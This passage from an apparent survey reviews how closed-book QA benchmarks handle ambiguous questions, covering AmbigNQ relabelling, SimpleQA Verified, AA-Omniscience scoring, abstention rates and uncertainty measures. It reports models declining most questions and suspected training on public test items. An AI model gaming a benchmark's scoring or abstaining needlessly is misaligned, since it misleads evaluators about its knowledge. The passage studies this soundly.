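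Lee, Park and colleagues took a sample of 2,000 AmbigNQ questions and removed 321 whose answers change over time. Of the remaining 1,679, they relabelled 206 ambiguous questions as unambiguous and 15 unambiguous ones as ambiguous, which left 414 ambiguous questions. These counts imply that AmbigNQ had labelled about 605 of the 1,679 ambiguous. Under the new definition, about a third of those 605 lost the label, and the share of ambiguous questions fell from 36% to 25%.

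The change affects some of Min and colleagues' types of ambiguity more than others. The question about "What a Beautiful Name" should become unambiguous, because the group and its lead singer are two aspects of one performance. The question about the prime minister and the viceroy should also become unambiguous, because its answers form a list. The question about the two men called Clay Matthews still has conflicting answers.

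The *Harry Potter* question is harder to classify. A reply can give the dates of both the premiere and the general release without misleading anyone, and one could call them aspects of the same event. Yet Lee, Park and colleagues count a very similar question, when *The Simpsons* first aired, as ambiguous. It has one answer for the original short (April 1987) and another for the half-hour show (December 1989). Their criterion is clearer than "several plausible answers", but applying it still takes judgment. Two of the researchers agreed on 88% of 150 queries, but 50 of the 150 were visibly broken, such as "what is the", and should have been easy to label. If the two agreed on all 50, they agreed on 82 of the other 100.

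Tang and colleagues also trimmed AmbigNQ, but on different grounds, keeping a question only if its original wording supports more than one answer. The question of when the Ottoman Empire took over Palestine qualifies because the empire did so twice. The question of who landed the first quadruple jump in figure skating does not, although AmbigNQ lists separate answers for the first person and the first woman. "First" picks out one skater, and adding "woman" changes the question. By the same reasoning, the question of which rock is most common in the Earth's crust should probably be excluded too, because it is about the crust as a whole. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, use it as an example of an ambiguous AmbigNQ question, with mafic rocks as the answer for the oceanic crust and granite for the continental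 crust.

Tang and colleagues' rule is less convincing for words like "latest". They treat a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software as having a single answer, which is true on any given day. But a closed-book model can't determine the date of the reference answer. T5 had this problem when asked to name the secretary of state for Northern Ireland.

They also point out that a question can have more answers than a particular model knows. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, and Scarlett Johansson voiced it in the 2016 film. A model that has stored only one of these facts has no second answer to choose from, even though the question of who voiced the snake is just as ambiguous.

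### Why the rates differ

Whether a question is ambiguous when its possible answers differ only in level of detail depends on the definition. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, checked two sets of questions about images, E-VQA and InfoSeek. They counted a question as ambiguous if it didn't specify an attribute, a time, or a place or how precisely to name it. For example, one question asks which country or region an animal lives in, and both "United States" and "North America" could be correct. Ambiguity about place was the most common kind in both sets, at 27.5% and 30.3% of all questions. Lee, Park and colleagues would call many of these questions unambiguous, for the same reason as the question about the Colosseum.

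| Count by | What makes a question ambiguous | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Workers find several plausible answers in Wikipedia | AmbigNQ, test questions | 56% |
| Zhang and Choi | The answer depends on when or where someone asks | NQ-open | about 16.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | The question alone does not settle its interpretation | TriviaQA; FRAMES | 15.9%; 53.4% |
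| Lee, Park and colleagues | Valid answers conflict | AmbigNQ sample, without answers that change over time | 25% |
| Ma and colleagues | An attribute, time, place or level of detail is missing | E-VQA; InfoSeek | 59%; 47% |

The shares are based on different questions and different definitions, so they can't be ranked against each other. The relabelled sample is the exception because its questions stayed the same. Almost all of its fall from 36% to 25% came from requiring the answers to conflict.

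The best definition depends on how the rate will be used. The narrow definition suits a chatbot that has to decide whether to ask "Which Georgia do you mean?", because users don't want to be asked whether they mean the Colosseum's city or its continent. The broad definition is more useful for judging a closed-book score, because a model can lose the point even when its answer doesn't conflict with the reference, such as when it gives the bristlecone pine's peak instead of its state. Min and colleagues saw signs that such losses are common. In a hand-checked sample, their system correctly answered 13 of the 20 single-answer questions (65%), compared with an exact-match score of 42% on NQ-open as a whole. Twenty questions are too few to establish the size of the effect, and single-answer questions may also be easier for other reasons.

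## Test questions filtered or rewritten to have one answer

Designers of recent closed-book tests mostly avoid ambiguity by accepting only questions that seem to have a single correct answer. This keeps a model from losing a point for a reasonable interpretation that the answer key leaves out. Researchers can also rewrite an ambiguous question until only the reference answer fits.

### How SimpleQA admits a question

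OpenAI's SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions written by human annotators. Each question had to have one indisputable answer, so it had to specify what kind of answer it wanted. "Chicago" and the name of the law firm where they both worked are both correct answers to "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", so Wei and colleagues told the annotators to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. Similarly, annotators had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". The answer also had to stay the same over time. A question about Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name a season, but annotators could not add "as of 2023", which would have made the questions contrived.

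These rules help only with ambiguity that the writer notices. A second annotator therefore answered each question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped the question if the two answers differed. This is better than the check in Natural Questions, where annotators only judged whether a question looked ambiguous, because two people who answer differently can expose a second reading that neither noticed. But the check fails if both think of the same reading.

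To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the finished questions. Excluding mistakes by the grader and the annotator, 28 disagreements came from faults in the questions or references, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as those asking for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at an exhibition in Vancouver, but it was shown there in both 2014 and 2015. In other cases, reputable sources contradicted each other. The true error rate may be higher, because a third person who interprets a question in the most obvious way will also miss the less obvious interpretation.

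SimpleQA is also difficult by design. The question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models to each question and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong.

### Three grades and one score

From SimpleQA's three grades (correct, incorrect and not attempted), Wei and colleagues calculate an F-score, which has nothing to do with the word-counting F1 used for short answers:

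F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Here c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of its attempts that were correct. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and almost never declined, for an F-score of 38.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, but it declined to answer 35.0% of the questions, which raised its F-score to 35.0%.

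Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score still rewards a guess when the model is at least 50% sure of it, but it also rewards less certain guesses. Answering a question instead of declining adds 1 to the denominator and, if the answer has a probability p of being correct, an average of 2p to the numerator. This raises the score whenever p is greater than half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% benefits from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. A fixed penalty for wrong answers would avoid this, but someone has to choose its size.

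### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA had wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions on when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Nearly a third of the questions had dates as answers, so a model that was bad at dates would lose more points than it should. The table shows how the researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions and how each step changed the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

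| Step | Questions left | F-score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove similar questions | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources (answers other than numbers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
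| Remove conflicting sources (numbers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range around each number | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removals were for reasons other than ambiguity. The two steps that dealt with ambiguous questions and conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, which is four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. One likely reason is that, when choosing between similar questions in the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. A question with a wrong reference answer will usually meet that condition, because good models rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. Choosing hard questions this way therefore also collects faulty ones, so the test needs a careful check afterwards.

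Removing the 145 questions raised the F-score of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.5 points. In the last step, the researchers dropped 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, which lowered the score by 2.8 points. The final 55.6% is thus a cleaner measure than the original 55.1%, though the two are almost equal. But it depends on how many easy questions the researchers kept, so it isn't the share of obscure facts that Gemini knows.

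### A filter on whole facts

WikiProfile, the test that separates encoding from recall, has a stricter filter because it asks several questions about each fact, and rejecting any one of them removes the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes how the researchers gave each question to a language model with access to Google Search and rejected the question if the model returned several answers or needed clarification. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts passed, and a final check by hand reduced them to 2,150.

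More than half the facts could have been lost even if far fewer than half the questions were ambiguous. If each fact had four questions, and each question failed independently 18% of the time, only 45% of the facts would survive (0.82⁴).

Reverse questions probably make the filter harder to pass. "Where was Dante born?" has one answer, but "Who was born in Florence?" has many. To keep this fact, the question writer would have to add details until only Dante fitted. The filter is therefore more likely to remove ordinary facts about a person's birthplace or job than facts that link two things closely in both directions, such as a band and the club where it played its first gig.

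### Current scores with search switched off

These tests measure stored knowledge only if the model can't search. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools answer almost every question in SimpleQA Verified correctly.

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, starts from questions that many users had shown an interest in. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft an answer to each question with the help of search, and kept only the questions whose answers were supported by a Wikipedia page. They discarded every question that any of five open models could answer closed-book. Three people checked each of the rest, and 2,104 questions remained. Each was supposed to have one distinct answer that would not change over time, but one published example is "cristian mijares record". The reference answer gives a boxer's wins, losses and draws, which change with every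 fight, but the question doesn't specify boxing or a date.

Where the human checkers missed an ambiguity, the reference answer probably follows the reading in Gemini's draft, which may slightly favour Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers, but Cheng and colleagues found that a panel of graders from three companies ranked the models the same way.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses more specialised questions. Its *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program based on a language model writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a case that the Privy Council, a British court of appeal, decided in 2020. It removed a question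 about how much copper a mine would produce at a given price.

The table gives the highest accuracies, meaning the share of all questions that a model answered correctly. Search was off in all these tests.

| Test | Date of results | Highest accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.3%; o3 51.6%; GPT-5 50.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro 72.1% |
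| FACTS Parametric | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro 76.4%; Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2%; Grok 4 58.6% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | November 2025 | GPT-5 and Grok 4, both 39% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1 | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 67.2%; Claude Fable 5 65.4% |
| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Since October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 68%; Claude Opus 5.5 66% |

Google DeepMind (2025) published the December result for SimpleQA Verified, and Artificial Analysis (2026) published the September results for Claude Fable. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in under ten months, so the results from 2025 are weak evidence of what current models can recall. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has only 3,000 questions because the company removed those that had become too easy.

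The Claude Fable scores may partly reflect what another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had stored in its parameters, because Opus can answer requests to Fable that Anthropic's safety filters flag. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this had happened in about 8% of tasks across its tests of Claude Fable 5, mostly in scientific questions.

Test questions can also leak into training data. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience version 1.1 differed by 0.2 points on average, which suggests that publishing some of the questions has not inflated the scores much. For SimpleQA Verified, whose questions are all public, the research organisation Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on them.

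### How abstention changes the ranking

Even when each question has one clear answer, a model's accuracy depends on how readily it guesses. On SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3%, but Claude declined to answer 64.5% of them and Gemini only 1.1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 54.1% right and Gemini 55.9%. These similar figures don't show that the two models have equal knowledge, though, because Claude probably attempted the questions that were easiest for it.

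In August 2026, Epoch AI, which runs SimpleQA Verified itself, decided to make models guess by adding to every question an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With it, the average share of questions declined by the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes accuracy a fairer comparison of what the models can produce, though it also includes more lucky guesses. Epoch AI withdrew its older scores because they were no longer comparable.

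AA-Omniscience gives models the opposite instruction, to answer only if they are confident. Its main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the wrong answers from the correct ones:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions add nothing to the score. When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 was more accurate, at 39%, but it also gave more wrong answers and scored below zero.

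By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up 1.8 points from Claude Fable 5. But of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for the older model. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Wrong answers therefore made up 23.8% of all questions for the newer model (0.726 × 32.8%) and 22.0% for the older one (0.636 × 34.6%). Both models had an index of about 43, so Fable 5.1 was no more reliable by this measure.

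The same trade-off determines which model leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon is first on the leaderboard with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Gemini's hallucination rate is 11%, which, with its index, implies an accuracy of about 59%, roughly nine points below Claude Fable 5.1's. Gemini leads because it usually declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Accuracy better measures how many facts a model can recall, but the index is more useful to someone who has to rely on the answers.

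A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate is not evidence of knowledge. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate (1%), with only about a billion parameters.

### Rewriting the questions of older tests

Filtering can keep ambiguous questions out of a new test, but Natural Questions and TriviaQA already contain them. To find out how much these questions lower scores, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any passages, on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and on all 824 questions from FRAMES. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, and FRAMES questions also often require several steps. In every set, both models did significantly worse on the questions that the researchers' classifier had flagged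 as underspecified.

Flagged questions might simply be harder, so the researchers also had the two models rewrite them. Each model then answered the questions the other had rewritten. The table gives the percentage scores before and after rewriting, for word-counting F1 and for a model grader that allows partial credit.

| Flagged questions from | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, grader | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, grader |
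|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Only Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA fell, but the grader's score for the same answers rose by 3.3 points. The answers evidently became slightly better in content but shared fewer words with the references. For GPT-4o on Natural Questions, F1 rose by 20.3 points and the grader's score by 15.4, so some of the F1 gain probably came from answers worded more like the references.

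Huang and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from unclear questions rather than from the models. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but the experiment can't show whether they came from clearer questions or easier ones. The rewriting model saw the reference answer and was told to make the question answerable with it "without dispute". It could do this by clarifying what the question meant or by adding a clue to the answer. The researchers therefore call the results an upper bound.

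They also checked whether the rewriting models had copied words from the answers into the questions, using three measures of overlap that run from 0 to 1. They described all the averages as below 0.1, but three were slightly higher, up to 0.107, which is still low. However, on Natural Questions, one of the rewriting models raised the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words from 0.005 to 0.051. Even with averages this low, a few questions could contain the whole answer. More importantly, a clue need not share any words with the answer. For example, adding that a football club plays in sky blue would help a model arrive at "Manchester City" without raising the overlap.

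Clues matter most in questions that take several steps. To answer the FRAMES question about a vaccine, a model must first identify the composer and the disease that killed his father. The rewriting model also received the classifier's explanation, which gave typhoid as the probable cause of death. A rewrite that named typhoid would leave only the last step. GPT-4o's grader score rose more on FRAMES than on any other set, as one would expect if some rewrites had removed steps.

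The classifier misclassified roughly a quarter of the labelled questions, so many of the questions it flagged may already have been clear. Any improvement on those must have come from something other than removing an ambiguity. Huang and colleagues rewrote only flagged questions. If they had also rewritten clear ones in the same way, the gain on those would have shown how much the added clues helped.

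Some of the questions were faulty in other ways, like the TriviaQA question that mixes up two pieces of wedding music. HotpotQA has a question about the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals. Its reference answer is "Operation Neptune", which was the code name of the Normandy landings. A rewriting model that must keep the reference answer has to turn these questions into different ones. The higher score then shows that the tested model can answer the new questions, but not that it had misread the old ones.

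Even if the gains are taken at face value, their effect on a whole test varies widely. GPT-4o gained 7.8 points of F1 on the flagged TriviaQA questions, but these were only 15.9% of the sample, so its score on the full sample would rise by about 1.2 points. On FRAMES, where the classifier flagged more than half of the questions, the same calculation gives a rise of about 9 points.

### Clean scores on selected facts

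Filtering is the better method for comparing what models can recall. When a question has one settled answer, a wrong answer is much more likely to mean that the model lacks the fact or can't recall it. Rewriting is a less convincing measurement because it adjusts each question to fit a reference answer that may be wrong. It could still be a sensible way to repair an old test if people checked the reference answers first and the rewriting model didn't see them.

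But the filtered tests cover an unusual selection of facts. One SimpleQA question asks for the first and last name of the woman the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Few people would ask a chatbot this, and those who did would probably not specify that they wanted both names. FACTS Parametric is closer to ordinary use because it starts from users' interests, but Cheng and colleagues removed questions that called for a long answer, had several answers or were too easy for the open models. By contrast, annotators found several plausible answers to more than half of the test questions in AmbigNQ, which came from real searches.

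A high score on SimpleQA Verified therefore doesn't show how a model will handle an ambiguous question, such as when the first *Harry Potter* film came out. The model may have learned both the premiere date and the general release date but give only one. A test that includes only questions with one answer gives developers no reason to correct this.

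## Uncertainty about the question and uncertainty about the fact

A model answering the question of when the first *Harry Potter* film came out can be unsure in two ways. It may not know whether the question means the London premiere or the opening in cinemas, and it may not know the dates. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023), Cole, Zhang and colleagues separate the two by writing the probability that a model gives answer a to question q as a sum over the question's readings, d:

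P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q)

P(d | q) is the probability that the model interprets question q as reading d, and P(a | d) is the probability that it gives answer a under that reading. The model is uncertain about the question when several readings have substantial probability, and uncertain about the fact when several answers have substantial probability under a given reading. The formula is an idealisation, because a language model doesn't choose a reading and then look up the answer in separate steps.

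### The same probability for two reasons

Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.7 on the cinema reading and 0.3 on the premiere, and knows each date with probability 0.9. If its mistakes never happen to match the other date, its answers have these probabilities:

- 16 November, the cinema date: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- 4 November, the premiere date: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- any other date: 0.10

If the references contain only the premiere date, the model scores 0.27 on average, although it knows that date with probability 0.9.

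Another model uses only the cinema reading and is 63% sure of the date. It also answers "16 November" with probability 0.63, so a test that accepts only the cinema date gives both models the same average score. Asking each model many times might reveal a difference, since the one-reading model could spread its wrong answers over many dates. But its training data may also have included 4 November in articles about the film, leading it to confuse the two dates. If it gave that date with probability 0.27, the two models would produce the same answers equally often, and repeating this question closed-book could not distinguish them.

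The difference matters because clarifying the question helps only one of the two models. If the person asking explains that they mean the release in cinemas, the two-reading model's chance of giving the right date rises from 0.63 to 0.9. The one-reading model's chance stays at 0.63, because it already had the right reading and is uncertain about the date itself.

A retrieved document would help to separate the cases. If a model takes "4 November" from a passage about the premiere, the passage shows which reading the model followed and removes most of the doubt about the date. A passage with both dates would reveal less. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigNQ questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that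 passages can supply missing facts but can't show what the person meant.

### Confidence from repeated answers

Cole and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could answer only when it was likely to be right. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, closed-book. For each question they took its main answer, built from the likeliest token at every step, and ten more answers sampled with some randomness. They then compared four measures of confidence in the main answer:

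- Likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the text of the answer.
- Repetition is the share of the ten samples that match the main answer.
- Diversity is 1 minus the number of different answers divided by ten, so it is higher when the samples vary less.
- For self-verification, the model sees the ten samples and judges whether its main answer is true. The measure is the probability it gives to "True".

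If the samples for the film question contain 16 November six times, 4 November three times and 14 November once, repetition is 0.6 and diversity is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

The table shows how well each measure worked on clear questions from Natural Questions and on AmbigNQ, which mixes clear and ambiguous ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns give the largest share of questions that PaLM could answer with at least 80% accuracy if it answered only those with the highest confidence.

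| Measure | Clear questions, AUROC | Clear questions, share answered | Mixed questions, AUROC | Mixed questions, share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.843 | 44.2% | 0.731 | 17.4% |
| Repetition | 0.830 | 45.4% | 0.821 | 26.2% |
| Diversity | 0.814 | 44.8% | 0.767 | 16.1% |
| Self-verification | 0.712 | 9.0% | – | – |

Likelihood and repetition were about equally good on clear questions, but likelihood became much less useful on the mixed set. Part of that drop may come from the prompt rather than from ambiguity. On the mixed set, the prompt encouraged PaLM to write out a reading of an ambiguous question before answering it, so the likelihood also depended on how PaLM worded that reading, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge. Repetition had an even larger advantage in a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions. That model could answer 52.9% of the mixed questions at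 80% accuracy using repetition, and 27.3% using likelihood.

High repetition doesn't mean that the model has interpreted the question as the person intended. A model that always takes the cinema reading and has learned the date will give the same answer ten times, with a repetition score of 1, even if the person meant the premiere. Cole and colleagues would still count that answer as correct, because they accepted any answer that fitted one of the readings. When the samples do vary, the measure can't show whether the variation comes from uncertainty about the question or about the fact.

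The same problem affects newer measures. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores on five models and found that the scores predicted errors better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. One of their questions was how many levels there are in *Pac-Man*. The answer is 256 in total, or 21 counting only the levels before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor based on how much the sampled answers varied in meaning put the chance of a mistake at 73.8%. When the researchers added an estimate of the question's ambiguity, the predicted chance fell to almost zero. But the ambiguity estimate was unreliable. It was 0.53 for the *Pac-Man* question and 0.44 for a clear question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

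Ambiguity does not always make confidence measures much less accurate. *MAQA* (2024) compared AmbigNQ with questions that explicitly require several answers, and found that the measures lost less accuracy on the ambiguous questions. An ambiguous question usually still requires only one answer, so a model may settle on one reading and repeat it.

### Recognising an ambiguous question

Cole and colleagues also tried to predict which questions the AmbigNQ workers had labelled ambiguous. They counted disagreements among the ten samples, checked whether PaLM wrote out an interpretation of the question first, and asked it for the label directly. The best method was right 58% of the time on a set in which 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so calling every question ambiguous would have been almost as accurate. They suspect that most queries are somewhat ambiguous without their original context.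 For example, people who ask where the World Cup will be usually want the host country, but fans who live there may want the cities.

Gaps in a model's knowledge can also make ambiguity harder to detect, as Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Answers to Interpretations*. A model that has stored only one of the film's dates may give it for both readings, which makes the question look clear. A model that has to guess may give different dates for two wordings of the same reading, which makes the question look ambiguous. When the researchers kept the clarified questions the same and changed only the model that answered them, smaller models lowered the AUROC for detecting ambiguity in AmbigNQ by up to 4.2 points.

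Nahum and colleagues therefore leave the answers out. A model writes clarified versions of the question and groups those with the same meaning. It can also estimate how likely each reading is. The program then calculates the entropy of the readings:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of reading k. The entropy is 0.88 bits for the model that assigns 0.7 to the cinema reading and 0.3 to the premiere, and 0 for the model with a single reading. In principle, entropy can therefore distinguish two models that a closed-book score cannot, if the readings a model lists are the ones it uses when it answers.

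In practice, the gain on AmbigNQ was negligible. The best version without answers had an average AUROC of 0.670 across three models, against 0.667 for the best method that used answers. (AUROC here is the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than a clear one.) The new method needs much less computation, and it did better on questions about images and on requests for database queries. It still depends on the model's knowledge, since a model with information about only one Clay Matthews can't list the other.

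A model's internal activity may hold more information about whether a question is ambiguous than its answers do. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on AmbigNQ and found that measures of how much its answers varied detected ambiguity with an AUROC of only about 0.54. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.71 to 0.73, though these classifiers may partly have learned which topics the AmbigNQ workers tended to find ambiguous.

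Lee, Park and colleagues count a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict, so their program, ARCHIVE, examines how answers differ instead of how many there are. It first uses a small classifier to catch visibly broken queries such as "what is the". For other questions, it has a language model list possible answers five times and keeps up to ten different ones. Another model labels whether each answer implies, contradicts or is compatible with each of the others. This separates the question about the Colosseum, whose answers are compatible, from the one about the capital of Georgia. A final classifier uses the question and these labels to predict whether the question is ambiguous. The researchers inserted false answers during training so that the classifier would learn to ignore a single invented answer that contradicts all the rest.

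ARCHIVE was trained and tested on QuireQA, a set of 4,703 queries that combines relabelled AmbigNQ questions with web searches, questions about things that share a name, and requests written for chatbots. On the full test set, with reference passages where available, its F1 was 89.1% for ambiguous queries and 89.9% for unambiguous ones. F1 here is calculated from labels for whole questions, not from words. But two thirds of the ambiguous queries in QuireQA are broken fragments, which ARCHIVE recognised almost perfectly.

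On factual questions without passages, ARCHIVE's F1 scores were 61.3% for ambiguous questions and 85.7% for clear ones. These scores imply an accuracy of about 79%, compared with about 67% for calling every question clear, and suggest that ARCHIVE found only about half of the ambiguous questions. The best competing method had a lower F1 for ambiguous questions, 50.9%. ARCHIVE's results can't be compared directly with the 58% from 2023, because Lee, Park and colleagues used different questions and a narrower definition that excludes many borderline cases.

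Asking a model directly whether a question was ambiguous was less successful. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4.1, when given no passages, recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions but also called 51.8% of the clear ones ambiguous. Its overall accuracy was about 64%, the best of the ten models, compared with 57.5% for always answering "ambiguous". All ten models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better.

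### Answering, listing, asking or abstaining

Models rarely act on any ambiguity they recognise. When Su and Cardie simply prompted ten models for an answer, without passages, the models requested clarification for between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest rate, but it requested clarification slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%), so it was not responding to the ambiguity. Supplying passages made most of the models ask even less often.

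Su and Cardie describe this as "knowing but not showing". They attribute it to training that rewards responses people rate as helpful, which they say teaches models to answer directly without expressing uncertainty. This is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. The prompts may account for part of the gap, because one asked for an answer and the other asked the model to look for several interpretations. "Knowing" is also too strong a word for a model that calls half of all clear questions ambiguous.

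A model that does detect the ambiguity in the film question can respond in several ways. The table shows how each response would be graded under SimpleQA's rules, first with only the premiere date as the reference answer and then with only the cinema date.

| Response | Reference: 4 November (premiere) | Reference: 16 November (cinemas) |
|---|---|---|
| "16 November 2001" | Incorrect | Correct |
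| "It opened in cinemas on 16 November 2001" | Incorrect or not attempted | Correct |
| "It premiered on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November" | Correct | Correct |
| "Do you mean the premiere or the general release?" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

Stating which reading of the question an answer uses helps the person asking see whether the model has answered the question they meant, but it improves the test score little or not at all. The label in the second row depends on whether the grader judges that the cinema date contradicts the premiere date. Giving both dates is safest, although a grader that treats them as a list of guesses might label the answer "not attempted". Exact match is stricter and accepts only the bare date.

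Asking for clarification and abstaining receive the same label even though they can reflect different doubts. On a test that counts only correct answers, both score worse on average than a guess. If the score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, abstaining can be the best choice even for a model that knows the facts. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right about each date but considers the two readings equally likely to match the reference. Its answer has a 45% chance of being marked correct and a 55% chance of being marked wrong, so it would lose 0.1 points on average by answering. It would do better to abstain, but the abstention would look like a gap in its knowledge.

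Users may value clarifying questions more than these tests reward them. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) compared a list of all the answers with a short question such as "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" Three people judged the two responses to each of 100 ambiguous questions. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, and there was no majority in the other 8. They unanimously preferred the list only when the question had three or fewer readings. But every question was ambiguous, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a chatbot that also asked for clarification on half of their clear questions.

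In a 2025 survey, *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, Tanjim, In and colleagues rate silently rewriting the user's question as high risk if the rewrite is wrong, because the user doesn't notice it. They rate a long answer that covers several readings as low risk and a clarifying question as no risk. The last rating seems too favourable, since a needless question wastes the user's time and a badly written one may leave out the reading they had in mind.

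The best response also depends on how many of the answers a model knows. Tang and colleagues estimate this with a method called CircleClar. The model repeatedly lists all plausible answers to the original question. For each answer, it writes a clarified question that should lead to that answer, then answers the clarified question several times. An answer counts as known if the model gives it often enough. For the film, the model might list 4 November, write a question about when the film premiered in London, and answer it several times to see whether 4 November comes up again. It can then abstain if no answer passes, answer if one does, and ask for clarification if several do. The check measures only consistency, so a wrong date can pass if the model gives it repeatedly.

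Many tests of abstention don't distinguish doubt about the question from doubt about the fact. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts hedging, "I don't know" and a request for clarification as the same outcome. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats failures to abstain in general as a model answering a different question from the one intended. That describes a model that gives the cinema release date to someone who meant the premiere, but it fits less well when a model understands the question and makes up the date.

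More reasoning does not seem to solve the problem by itself. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining, and that larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt helped somewhat. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models with 3 to 9 billion parameters when to ask and what to ask, with a separate reward for how informative each clarifying question was. Every training question must be labelled as ambiguous or clear, so the model learns the definition of ambiguity used in the labels.

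## Scoring a long answer against a list of readings

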